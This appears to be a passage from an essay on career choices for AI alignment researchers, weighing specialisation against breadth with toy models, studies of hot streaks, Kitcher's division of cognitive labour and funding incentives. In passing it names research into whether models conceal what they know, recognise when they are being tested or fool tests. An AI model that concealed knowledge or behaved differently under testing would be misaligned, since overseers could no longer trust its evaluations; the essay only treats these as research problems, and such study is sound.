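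Nanda's career shows that someone can gain depth quickly in a new subfield. He told 80,000 Hours that interpretability was tiny but exciting when he joined, and that people who enter a fast-growing field can soon be among its most experienced members. He attributed his success mostly to luck. Others presumably entered equally small subfields that never grew, and interviewers are less likely to ask them for advice.

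80,000 Hours puts more weight on personal fit than on any rule about breadth. Ngo also thinks that the difference between a great fit and a mediocre one usually matters more than the difference between two AI safety jobs. Because people can come to enjoy work as they get better at it, 80,000 Hours advises them to give themselves time to get good at something before switching. But it also advises researchers to be uncertain about their own agendas, and says that doctoral students can easily become tied to a topic they don't believe in.

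The best-known advice on leaving a field comes from *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986), a talk to researchers by Richard Hamming, a mathematician who did pioneering work on error-correcting codes at Bell Labs. Most of the talk favours depth. Hamming says great scientists are usually completely committed to their problem, and he compares knowledge to compound interest, because the more people know, the faster they learn. But when someone asked how to cope with fame, he advised researchers to make a significant change of field about every seven years.

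Hamming thought people use up their ideas in one area. He described older colleagues who had found a technique that worked and kept using it after the world had changed. He moved from numerical analysis to hardware and then to software, and once error-correcting codes were established, he refused even to read papers about them. He advised finding "something nearby" rather than making a distant move, such as from music to theoretical physics.

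Hamming based all this on watching colleagues, reading biographies and questioning scientists about their work, so we learn little from it about people who changed field every seven years and achieved nothing. The machine learning researchers who kept to their old topics after 2012 lost impact, which supports his warning about old techniques but not any particular number of years.

The advisers disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how fast people learn and fields change. Hamming had in mind a career of several decades, in which someone could build expertise and use it for years before leaving a field. Ngo and Nanda think a capable beginner can start useful work within months, so a wrong choice wastes little time. If they are right, seven years is a very long time to wait before reconsidering a specialism in alignment. But their estimates apply best to young subfields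 that rely on experiments. Agent foundations may take much longer to learn, and Ngo says theoretical work seems to require exceptional mathematical skill as well as knowledge of machine learning and philosophy.

### What short timelines change

The disagreement is sharpest over doctorates, which take four to six years. Rogers-Smith says they look bad if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is five years away, because students would probably do nothing useful in time. He thinks this is less of a problem if AGI is 15 years away. 80,000 Hours argues that the decision doesn't depend much on when AGI arrives, because some roles suit a person far better than others and a student can do useful work during the doctorate. Ngo advises students to make sure their supervisor would be excited about research relevant to alignment.

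Much of this dispute is about how useful people are while they learn. If the newcomer in the model produced half a unit in her first year instead of nothing, she would break even at a 20 per cent chance of supersession instead of 13 per cent. A student with a good supervisor and a relevant topic may therefore lose little by doing a doctorate, but one who spends three years on something unrelated could lose most of the time she has.

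Short timelines also leave less time for knowledge to become outdated. Suppose research stops mattering after a certain number of years, because AI systems do all of it or dangerous systems have already arrived. The break-even chance of supersession then depends on how many years are left.

| Years left | Already trained | Must spend the first year learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | None: the generalist always produces more |
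| 3 | 46% | 5% |
| 5 | 35% | 13% |
| 10 | 21% | 13% |

A trained specialist has more reason to keep using her expertise when time is short. A newcomer with two years left should not spend one of them learning, because even if her expertise were certain not to be superseded, she would produce 1.6 units in total and a generalist would produce 2. When she has five years or more, extra time hardly changes her break-even point, because she can use her expertise for longer but it is also more likely to become obsolete.

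Most people are unsure how long they have, and planning for the average can mislead them. Suppose a newcomer thinks two years and ten years are equally likely, and h is 10 per cent. If she spends the first year learning a specialism, she can expect to produce only about 0.1 units more than a generalist. If she planned for the average of six years, she would expect a lead of about 0.5 units. Starting with something that takes less than a year to learn would protect her against the shorter timeline. She can also change her plans later. 80,000 Hours points out that it is relatively easy to drop out of a doctorate if new evidence suggests AGI is closer.

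### Exploring before concentrating

A researcher can choose between breadth and depth more than once in a career. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. They found that people often had their most successful periods when they explored several topics and then concentrated on one.

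A hot streak is a period in which someone produces several high-impact works close together. Liu and colleagues measured impact by auction prices for artists, audience ratings on the film website IMDb for directors, and citations over ten years for scientists. They sorted each person's works into styles or topics. For scientists, they grouped papers that shared many references. They then measured how widely a person's work was spread:

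H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₘ log pₘ) / log n

Here p₁ is the share of works on the first topic, m is the number of topics and n is the number of works. For a scientist with five papers, H is 0 if all are on one topic, 1 if each is on a different topic, and about 0.42 if three are on one topic and two on another. The chemist John Fenn's H fell from 0.55 before his hot streak to 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on electrospray ionisation, the work that won him a Nobel Prize in 2002.

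The researchers compared these careers with versions in which the hot streak started at a random point. In the real careers, work was more varied than expected before a hot streak and more concentrated during it. When people explored and then concentrated, the chance that a hot streak began was 20.5 per cent above the baseline for artists, 13.8 per cent for directors and 19.2 per cent for scientists. The chance was below the baseline when people explored without concentrating afterwards or concentrated without exploring first.

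These differences are modest. If a scientist's baseline chance were 10 per cent, an increase of 19.2 per cent would raise it to about 12. It is also uncertain whether the focus causes the success. Someone who has just found a very promising idea will naturally concentrate on it, so the discovery may produce both the focus and the later success. The pattern held when Liu and colleagues controlled for career stage, previous impact and other individual characteristics, but they say other factors may also contribute.

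According to the study's preprint, scientists tended to explore in small teams and then concentrate in large ones. The topic they settled on was less likely to be the newest, most cited or most popular of those they had tried. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people weigh several possibilities before committing. In alignment, this counts against simply choosing whichever method attracted the most attention last month.

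A researcher can explore in this sense without changing subfield, because the study divides each person's own work into topics and compares their variety with that person's average. Fenn's earlier topics included the behaviour of molecules on hot surfaces and pairs of bound molecules, and a chemist in another speciality might have seen all of them as one subject. Anna could explore probes, steering and SAEs while staying in interpretability, and so avoid most of the pivot penalty.

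### What to specialise in

Specialising in a problem instead of a method reduces the risk that your expertise will become obsolete. Suppose Anna had specialised in finding out whether a model conceals what it knows. She could have used SAEs in 2024, turned to linear probes in 2025 and read the model's written reasoning where that worked better. Each change would have taken time, but her knowledge of what counts as concealment and which tests a model can fool would have remained useful.

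Specialising in a problem can be risky, because the problem can become peripheral, as Christopher Potts's did when language models arrived. A method can also outlast any one problem, as linear probes have. Before committing to a problem, a researcher can ask whether it would still matter if somebody found a much better method. Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error would no longer matter, but concealment probably would, because people would still have to decide whether to trust the new method.

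Another approach is to keep one deep skill and a working knowledge of the subjects around it. Suppose the time this takes lowers Anna's output from 1.6 to 1.5 units a year while her subfield is live, but the breadth raises it from 0.7 to 0.85 after the subfield is superseded. Over five years, she would produce more with the extra breadth if the yearly chance of supersession were above about 17 per cent. If she thought the chance was lower, she would do better to specialise fully. Breadth is useful mainly in nearby subjects. For example, an interpretability researcher who can read evaluation papers critically could move towards evaluations if her method fails, and she may be the first to notice the failure.

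Moving gradually to adjacent topics keeps more of a specialist's skill in use than one large jump does. Google DeepMind says that interpretability researchers' skills, tools and taste transfer well to important problems outside their traditional work. If so, s is high for them, and they can reasonably specialise even in a risky method. But that judgement comes from experienced researchers, and a student who knows only how to train SAEs should assume a lower value.

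### Checking after two weeks

Researchers also need a way to notice when they should stop. For work that starts from curiosity instead of a defined task, Google DeepMind recommends a time limit fixed in advance, and aims for two weeks. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start somewhere that is likely to produce useful findings, such as a new kind of model that few people have examined.
2. Follow whatever looks interesting, but stop every few days to ask what the main idea is.
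3. When the time is up, try to show that the findings make something possible on a proxy task. The researcher can choose this task afterwards.
4. If no such task exists, drop the project or set one further time limit. A person outside the project should preferably help with this decision.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, for example, Nanda describes how his team read through records of Gemini 3's behaviour during reinforcement learning without knowing what they would find. Starting with a leading model made it more likely that anything strange would matter, and a time limit kept the team from pursuing a curiosity for months.

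The obvious objection is that hard problems need longer. Suppose a good idea has the same chance each week of producing a first encouraging result. If that result takes one week on average, 86 per cent of good ideas will have produced one within two weeks. If it takes ten weeks on average, only 18 per cent will, so a researcher who always stopped after two weeks would abandon most of her good ideas. A two-week extension would raise the 18 per cent to only 33 per cent.

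The DeepMind team accepts much of this. It says that strict time limits may prevent some breakthroughs, that its own members disagree about how much undirected work to do, and that projects with slow experiments need longer periods. It also says a researcher can continue after the check if she still has ideas or sees signs of progress, as long as she makes a deliberate decision to. The team thinks more researchers persist too long with a failing idea than give up too soon, but it gives no figures for either.

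Its best answer is that a researcher can give up an approach without giving up the problem. She might work on detecting concealment for years, trying each method for two weeks. That works when approaches are quick to try, but less well for a mathematical theory that shows no result until most of it is in place. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also warns that researchers who try to pursue both understanding and measured success end up pursuing only the measure, and advises them to commit to one.

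A failed two-week project is evidence about the approach Anna tried, but very weak evidence about the whole subfield. She has reason to consider leaving if ten varied approaches fail and other teams report the same.

### Whether Anna should leave

Suppose Anna has spent most of her four years designing SAEs. She is considering whether to continue, use her skill with activations to study whether models recognise when they are being tested, or move to agent foundations. She assumes that in each case she would eventually produce 1.6 units a year, falling to 0.7 once her expertise is superseded, and makes rough guesses about the rest.

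| Option | Time before she produces anything | Yearly chance of supersession | Expected output over five years | Expected output over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue designing SAEs | None | 50% | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Study whether models recognise tests | Six months | 20% | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Move to agent foundations | Two years | 10% | 3.9 | 0 |

The table doesn't list her four years of work as a reason to stay, because she can't get them back whatever she does next. They matter only because they let her produce something immediately if she continues, or after six months if she makes the adjacent move.

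Anna should probably make the adjacent move if she has five years, but if she has only two, it is about as good as staying. Agent foundations would be the better choice over five years if each unit of work there did about a third more good than one on test recognition. She might well believe this, given how few people work there, but she would also have to believe that she could become good at the mathematics. If she has never enjoyed proving theorems, 1.6 units a year is probably far too optimistic.

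Her guess that SAEs have a 50 per cent chance of being superseded each year matters a great deal, so she should test it before resigning. She could compare her best SAE with a linear probe on a practical task, as Smith and colleagues did at DeepMind, and decide beforehand what result would persuade her to stay. If the SAE clearly outperformed the probe on several such tasks, and she lowered her estimate to 20 per cent, she could expect 5.9 units over five years by continuing, which is more than she could expect by moving.

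She could also test the alternative, for example by spending two weeks with a colleague in evaluations, looking for a case where steering reveals something that existing tests miss. The colleague would know what evaluators have already tried. The trial would show her whether her skills transfer and give her some evidence of whether she likes the work.

If both tests favour moving, Anna need not wait for a suitable vacancy. Ngo mentions a friend who has worked at four leading alignment organisations, each time in a job that did not exist until she suggested that they hire someone with her skills. Anna could propose a post combining interpretability and evaluations to a team whose evaluations have stopped working. She should ask before her savings or grant run out, since she may need six months before she has anything to show.

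## Why the field may need specialists that individual incentives discourage

When Anna compared her options, she ignored what her colleagues would do. If they all made the same estimates, they would start studying whether models recognise tests, and nobody would design SAEs or move to agent foundations. Each of them might have chosen well, but the field would have little other work to rely on if the popular approach failed.

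### The division of cognitive labour

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-rays, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist a better chance, so everyone uses X-rays. But only model-building would have worked, so the group would have done better if a few chemists had used the method they all thought was worse.

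Kitcher gives a real example from geology. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move the continents, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Even if the evidence at the time was against du Toit, Kitcher thinks it was better for geology that someone persisted.

In one version of Kitcher's model, a method with n researchers has a p(1 − e^(−kn)) chance of success, where p is its chance with unlimited researchers and k sets how quickly extra people help. To keep the algebra simple, he assumes the two methods can't both succeed. A field of N researchers should then divide between them whenever ln(p₁/p₂) is less than kN. If one method is twice as promising as the other and k is 0.1, any field with more than about seven people should put someone on the less promising method.

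### Twelve researchers and two approaches

Suppose 12 alignment researchers can each work on one of two approaches, a favourite and a long shot. An approach with n people working on it has a 0.6n/(n + 2) chance of success if it is the favourite and 0.3n/(n + 2) if it is the long shot. The approaches succeed or fail independently, unlike in Kitcher's model, so both might work.

| People on the favourite | People on the long shot | Favourite succeeds | Long shot succeeds | At least one succeeds |
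|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 51.4% | 0% | 51.4% |
| 11 | 1 | 50.8% | 10% | 55.7% |
| 9 | 3 | 49.1% | 18% | 58.3% |
| 8 | 4 | 48% | 20% | 58.4% |
| 6 | 6 | 45% | 22.5% | 57.4% |

The field does best with eight people on the favourite and four on the long shot. But if all 12 start on the favourite, someone who wants a success on her CV will stay, because being the first to leave would cut her chance of being on a successful approach from 51.4 per cent to 10 per cent.

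Someone who cares only about impact will leave the favourite. As the twelfth person on it, she raises its chance of success by less than one percentage point, while leaving would raise the field's chance of at least one success by more than four points. If everyone reasoned this way and knew the true chances, people would keep leaving until the field reached the best split.

A researcher may want to make AI safer but also need a salary, and an employer can see whether her approach succeeded much more easily than whether the field needed someone to try it.

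### How rewards can spread people out

Selfish researchers may also divide themselves well if a successful approach earns one prize and everyone working on it has the same chance of winning. With all 12 people on the favourite, each has a 4.3 per cent chance of a prize (51.4 divided by 12). The first to move to the long shot would have a 10 per cent chance, because she would be the only one working on it. People keep moving until nine are on the favourite and three on the long shot, which is almost as good for the field as the best split. Kitcher uses a similar calculation to argue that a desire for fame can help science.

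Michael Strevens developed this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Strevens explains the rule as a way of distributing resources among research programmes to benefit society as much as possible. A second discovery of the same thing usually adds little, so it makes sense to discourage people from pursuing a discovery that many others are already pursuing.

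The priority rule works less well when an approach needs several people to have any chance. If the long shot had no chance with fewer than three people, nobody would switch to it from the favourite on their own, even if success would bring them the whole prize. Kitcher's solution is for people to move together, as when the head of a laboratory changes direction and takes the students along. If three people in the example moved together, each would have a 6 per cent chance of the prize instead of 4.3 per cent.

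The rule also gives researchers little reason to check one another's work. Comparing SAEs with linear probes in 2024 would have saved many people time, but the result might have looked minor next to a new SAE design.

The most serious difficulty for alignment is that researchers need jobs before they receive credit for their work. *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026) describes work by the biologist Carl Bergstrom and the statistician Kevin Gross on why researchers avoid risky projects. Other scientists judge them by their output, and even sympathetic colleagues prefer a finished paper to an account of a risky project that failed. A theorist in agent foundations might need a decade to show that her approach works, and she would need an income throughout that time.

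Job insecurity doesn't always make people cautious, though. Bergstrom used to advise graduate students to play safe, but one recently told him he was willing to gamble because he was so unlikely to get an academic job anyway. Someone who expects every leading AI company to turn them down might also be willing to gamble. But if they want to impress employers soon, they are unlikely to choose a ten-year programme in mathematics.

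### Agreeing too early

Researchers can also all take the same approach because they believe the same misleading evidence. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients. Most researchers then abandoned the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, but Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that bacteria cause most ulcers, and won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

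The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this history in 2010 to motivate a model of how scientists learn from one another. Each simulated scientist repeats the following steps:

1. She chooses whichever of two methods she currently thinks is better.
2. She tries it 1,000 times and counts the successes.
3. She updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.

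If one method works 50 per cent of the time and another 49.9 per cent, the better method averages only one more success in 1,000 attempts, so the worse one will do at least as well almost half the time. If everyone sees the same unlucky results, they may all give up the better method. They then stop collecting evidence about it, so they never discover their mistake.

Zollman found that groups agreed sooner when everyone saw all the results, but they were wrong more often than groups in which each scientist saw only two colleagues' results. Strong initial beliefs also helped, because stubborn scientists kept testing a method after a bad result. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. The field needs people to disagree long enough to test the alternatives, but eventually to reach agreement.

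*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) ran similar simulations under a wider range of conditions and found that poor communication helped only when the methods were very similar, there were few scientists, or each collected little data. With ten scientists making 1,000 attempts per round, the benefit disappeared once the better method worked at least 52.5 per cent of the time. With 100 scientists and nearly equal methods, the fully connected group was right 99.1 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the sparsely connected group was right 100 per cent of the time but took 1,977 rounds.

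Some parts of alignment may meet the conditions for Zollman's result. Agent foundations, for example, has very few researchers, little data, and no easy way to tell which theory is closer to the truth. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that such simple models match real scientific communities only loosely. They also think there are better ways to avoid premature agreement than hiding results, such as demanding more evidence before abandoning an approach, or having some researchers keep exploring one that looks worse. Zollman's more general finding, that temporary disagreement helps, held in all the models they discuss. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things that help groups solve problems, including people's reluctance to change their minds, work by prolonging this disagreement.

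Specialists can provide some of this disagreement. The pivot penalty gives them a reason to stay with an unfashionable approach after others leave, so what hurts the individual may benefit the field. This helps only while the question is open. Someone who spent 2026 reducing SAE reconstruction error, without asking whether it made SAEs more useful, would preserve variety but lose a lot of time that could have gone to more useful work.

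### The dispute over curiosity-driven research

Alignment researchers disagree about whether their field has too little variety or too much undirected work. Commenting on the Google DeepMind interpretability team's December 2025 article, someone who is almost certainly Richard Ngo objected to choosing projects by how they would lead to impact, or by whether they would prove useful within ten years. A reply calls the commenter Richard, and he mentions his own research on coalitional agency, which Ngo has written about.

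Ngo argued that this way of choosing steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Before they had their theories, Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how those theories would change the world. He also complained that large parts of the field no longer try to solve alignment, writing that "everyone sure seems to have given up". He later clarified that this complaint was mainly about parts of the field other than DeepMind, whose approach he thought was more principled.

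Someone who appears to be Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that many people believe modest improvements can greatly reduce the risk from AI. He argued that the vast majority of the world's progress has been incremental, so anyone who thinks incremental work can succeed should usually prefer it. Another participant didn't expect any single piece of work to solve alignment. He thought a major paradigm shift might reduce the risk even further or waste a lot of time.

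In the example of the 12 researchers, choosing by impact leads people to the long shot if they know its chances. But if they think its potential is 3 per cent when it is really 30, the first person to consider switching expects to add about 0.5 points to the field's chance of success, compared with 0.7 points by staying, so she stays. Ngo's argument is strongest if people systematically underestimate fundamental research because they can't yet describe what it would achieve. If they overestimate it because they enjoy it, the same reasoning supports DeepMind's position.

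The historical evidence doesn't settle which mistake is more common. Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the equally curious people who found nothing. Shah's point about incremental progress doesn't settle it either, since a few breakthroughs could make much of the later incremental work possible.

DeepMind's article says that ideally some of the field should do curiosity-driven work. But the team thinks there is already too much of it relative to its value, because many researchers find it so appealing. It therefore advises the next researcher who could go either way to choose more practical work. This advice is compatible with wanting some people to stay on the long shot. The field would do better with four of the 12 researchers there than with either two or six.

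The disagreement therefore depends partly on how researchers are distributed now. The DeepMind team was writing mainly about interpretability and admits that it finds the distribution hard to judge. Ngo was writing about the whole field, where far more people work on interpretability than on agent foundations. Interpretability could have too much curiosity-driven work while alignment as a whole has too little research on the nature of intelligence.

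Curiosity can also make AI more dangerous. Another commenter pointed out that it drove much of the AI progress that created the problem, and worried that curious researchers would overlook risks that are hard to describe. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thought, while deep learning advanced by pursuing measurable results instead. Even if he is right, a good theory of intelligence could help someone build a more powerful system before anyone knew how to control it. A funder therefore needs to consider both a discovery's originality and what else it would make possible.

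### AI tools and popular topics

AI tools may make crowding worse. Musser describes a 2026 study in *Nature* by James Evans and colleagues, who analysed 41 million research papers and used a language model to pick out those that involved AI. The scientists who wrote these papers published more than three times as many articles as other scientists, and their careers advanced faster. But AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas.

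As in Kitcher's story, what helps an individual may narrow the work of the group. The study doesn't show that AI caused the whole difference in output, since productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. It also covers science in general, with tools ranging from specialised prediction programs to chatbots, so its figures may not apply to alignment.

However, a similar effect could occur in alignment. AI systems already make rapid progress on failures that have public benchmarks, so a researcher using these systems can produce more papers on sycophancy than on a problem without a benchmark. If employers count papers, the problem without a benchmark becomes a worse career choice even though it is no less important. A team could easily give each of its AI systems a different starting direction, as Wen's team did, but someone would still have to value the unusual results.

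### What funders can do

Funders can make a long shot more attractive by promising to support researchers who try it and fail. Suppose success is worth 1 to a researcher and failure is worth nothing. When nine people are on the favourite and three on the long shot, the next person to leave the favourite swaps a 49 per cent chance of success for a 20 per cent one. If a funder promised her something worth 0.36 if the long shot failed, moving would be worth about as much to her as staying (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.36 ≈ 0.49). The first person to leave would need a promise worth 0.46. A year's salary while she retrained might be enough, and the funder would pay it only if she failed.

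Anna thought she would need two years in agent foundations before she could contribute anything. With a one-year grant, she would have to apply for more money before she had a result to show, and the applications could cut into her research time, as Abram Demski's did. A longer grant addresses this problem, but a funder who commits for five years has less money for whatever becomes urgent in the third year.

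Evidence from universities suggests that job security encourages some people to explore. Musser reports a study by Dashun Wang and colleagues of 13,000 American academics in science and engineering. After getting tenure, those in laboratory fields such as biology published at least as much as before, while those in fields such as mathematics and economics published less. Wang attributes the drop to their branching out and taking more risks. The study followed people who had already succeeded, so it can't show what a long grant would do for a beginner. But if the pattern holds in alignment, security would change the choices of agent foundations researchers more than those of people who run experiments in large teams.

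Funders also need to tolerate failure when selecting projects. Bergstrom and Gross found that judging research before anyone has done it naturally favours projects likely to succeed. Bergstrom mentions a European programme for high-risk research that boasted of major advances from 80 per cent of its projects. The long shot in the example, with four people, would fail 80 per cent of the time. An alignment funder whose risky projects nearly all succeed is probably choosing safe ones.

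Bergstrom would prefer to fund people, let them follow their interests and evaluate the work afterwards. Specialists could then change approach without writing another proposal, but this system favours people with established reputations, and specialists may still choose safe projects if the evaluation counts papers. Alternatively, a funder could reject the clearly weak proposals and choose among the rest by lottery, with better odds for the most promising. Some unpopular approaches would then receive money even when the reviewers agreed. Funders would also have to compare plans with each other, because if each separately funds the most promising approach, the less promising ones get nothing.

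Some alignment funders pay for retraining. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has offered grants for study and career changes, and the Long-Term Future Fund has paid people to spend several months learning new skills. These grants mostly help people enter the field. No major alignment funder appears to promise established specialists, before they take up a risky problem, that it will pay for them to retrain if they fail to solve it.
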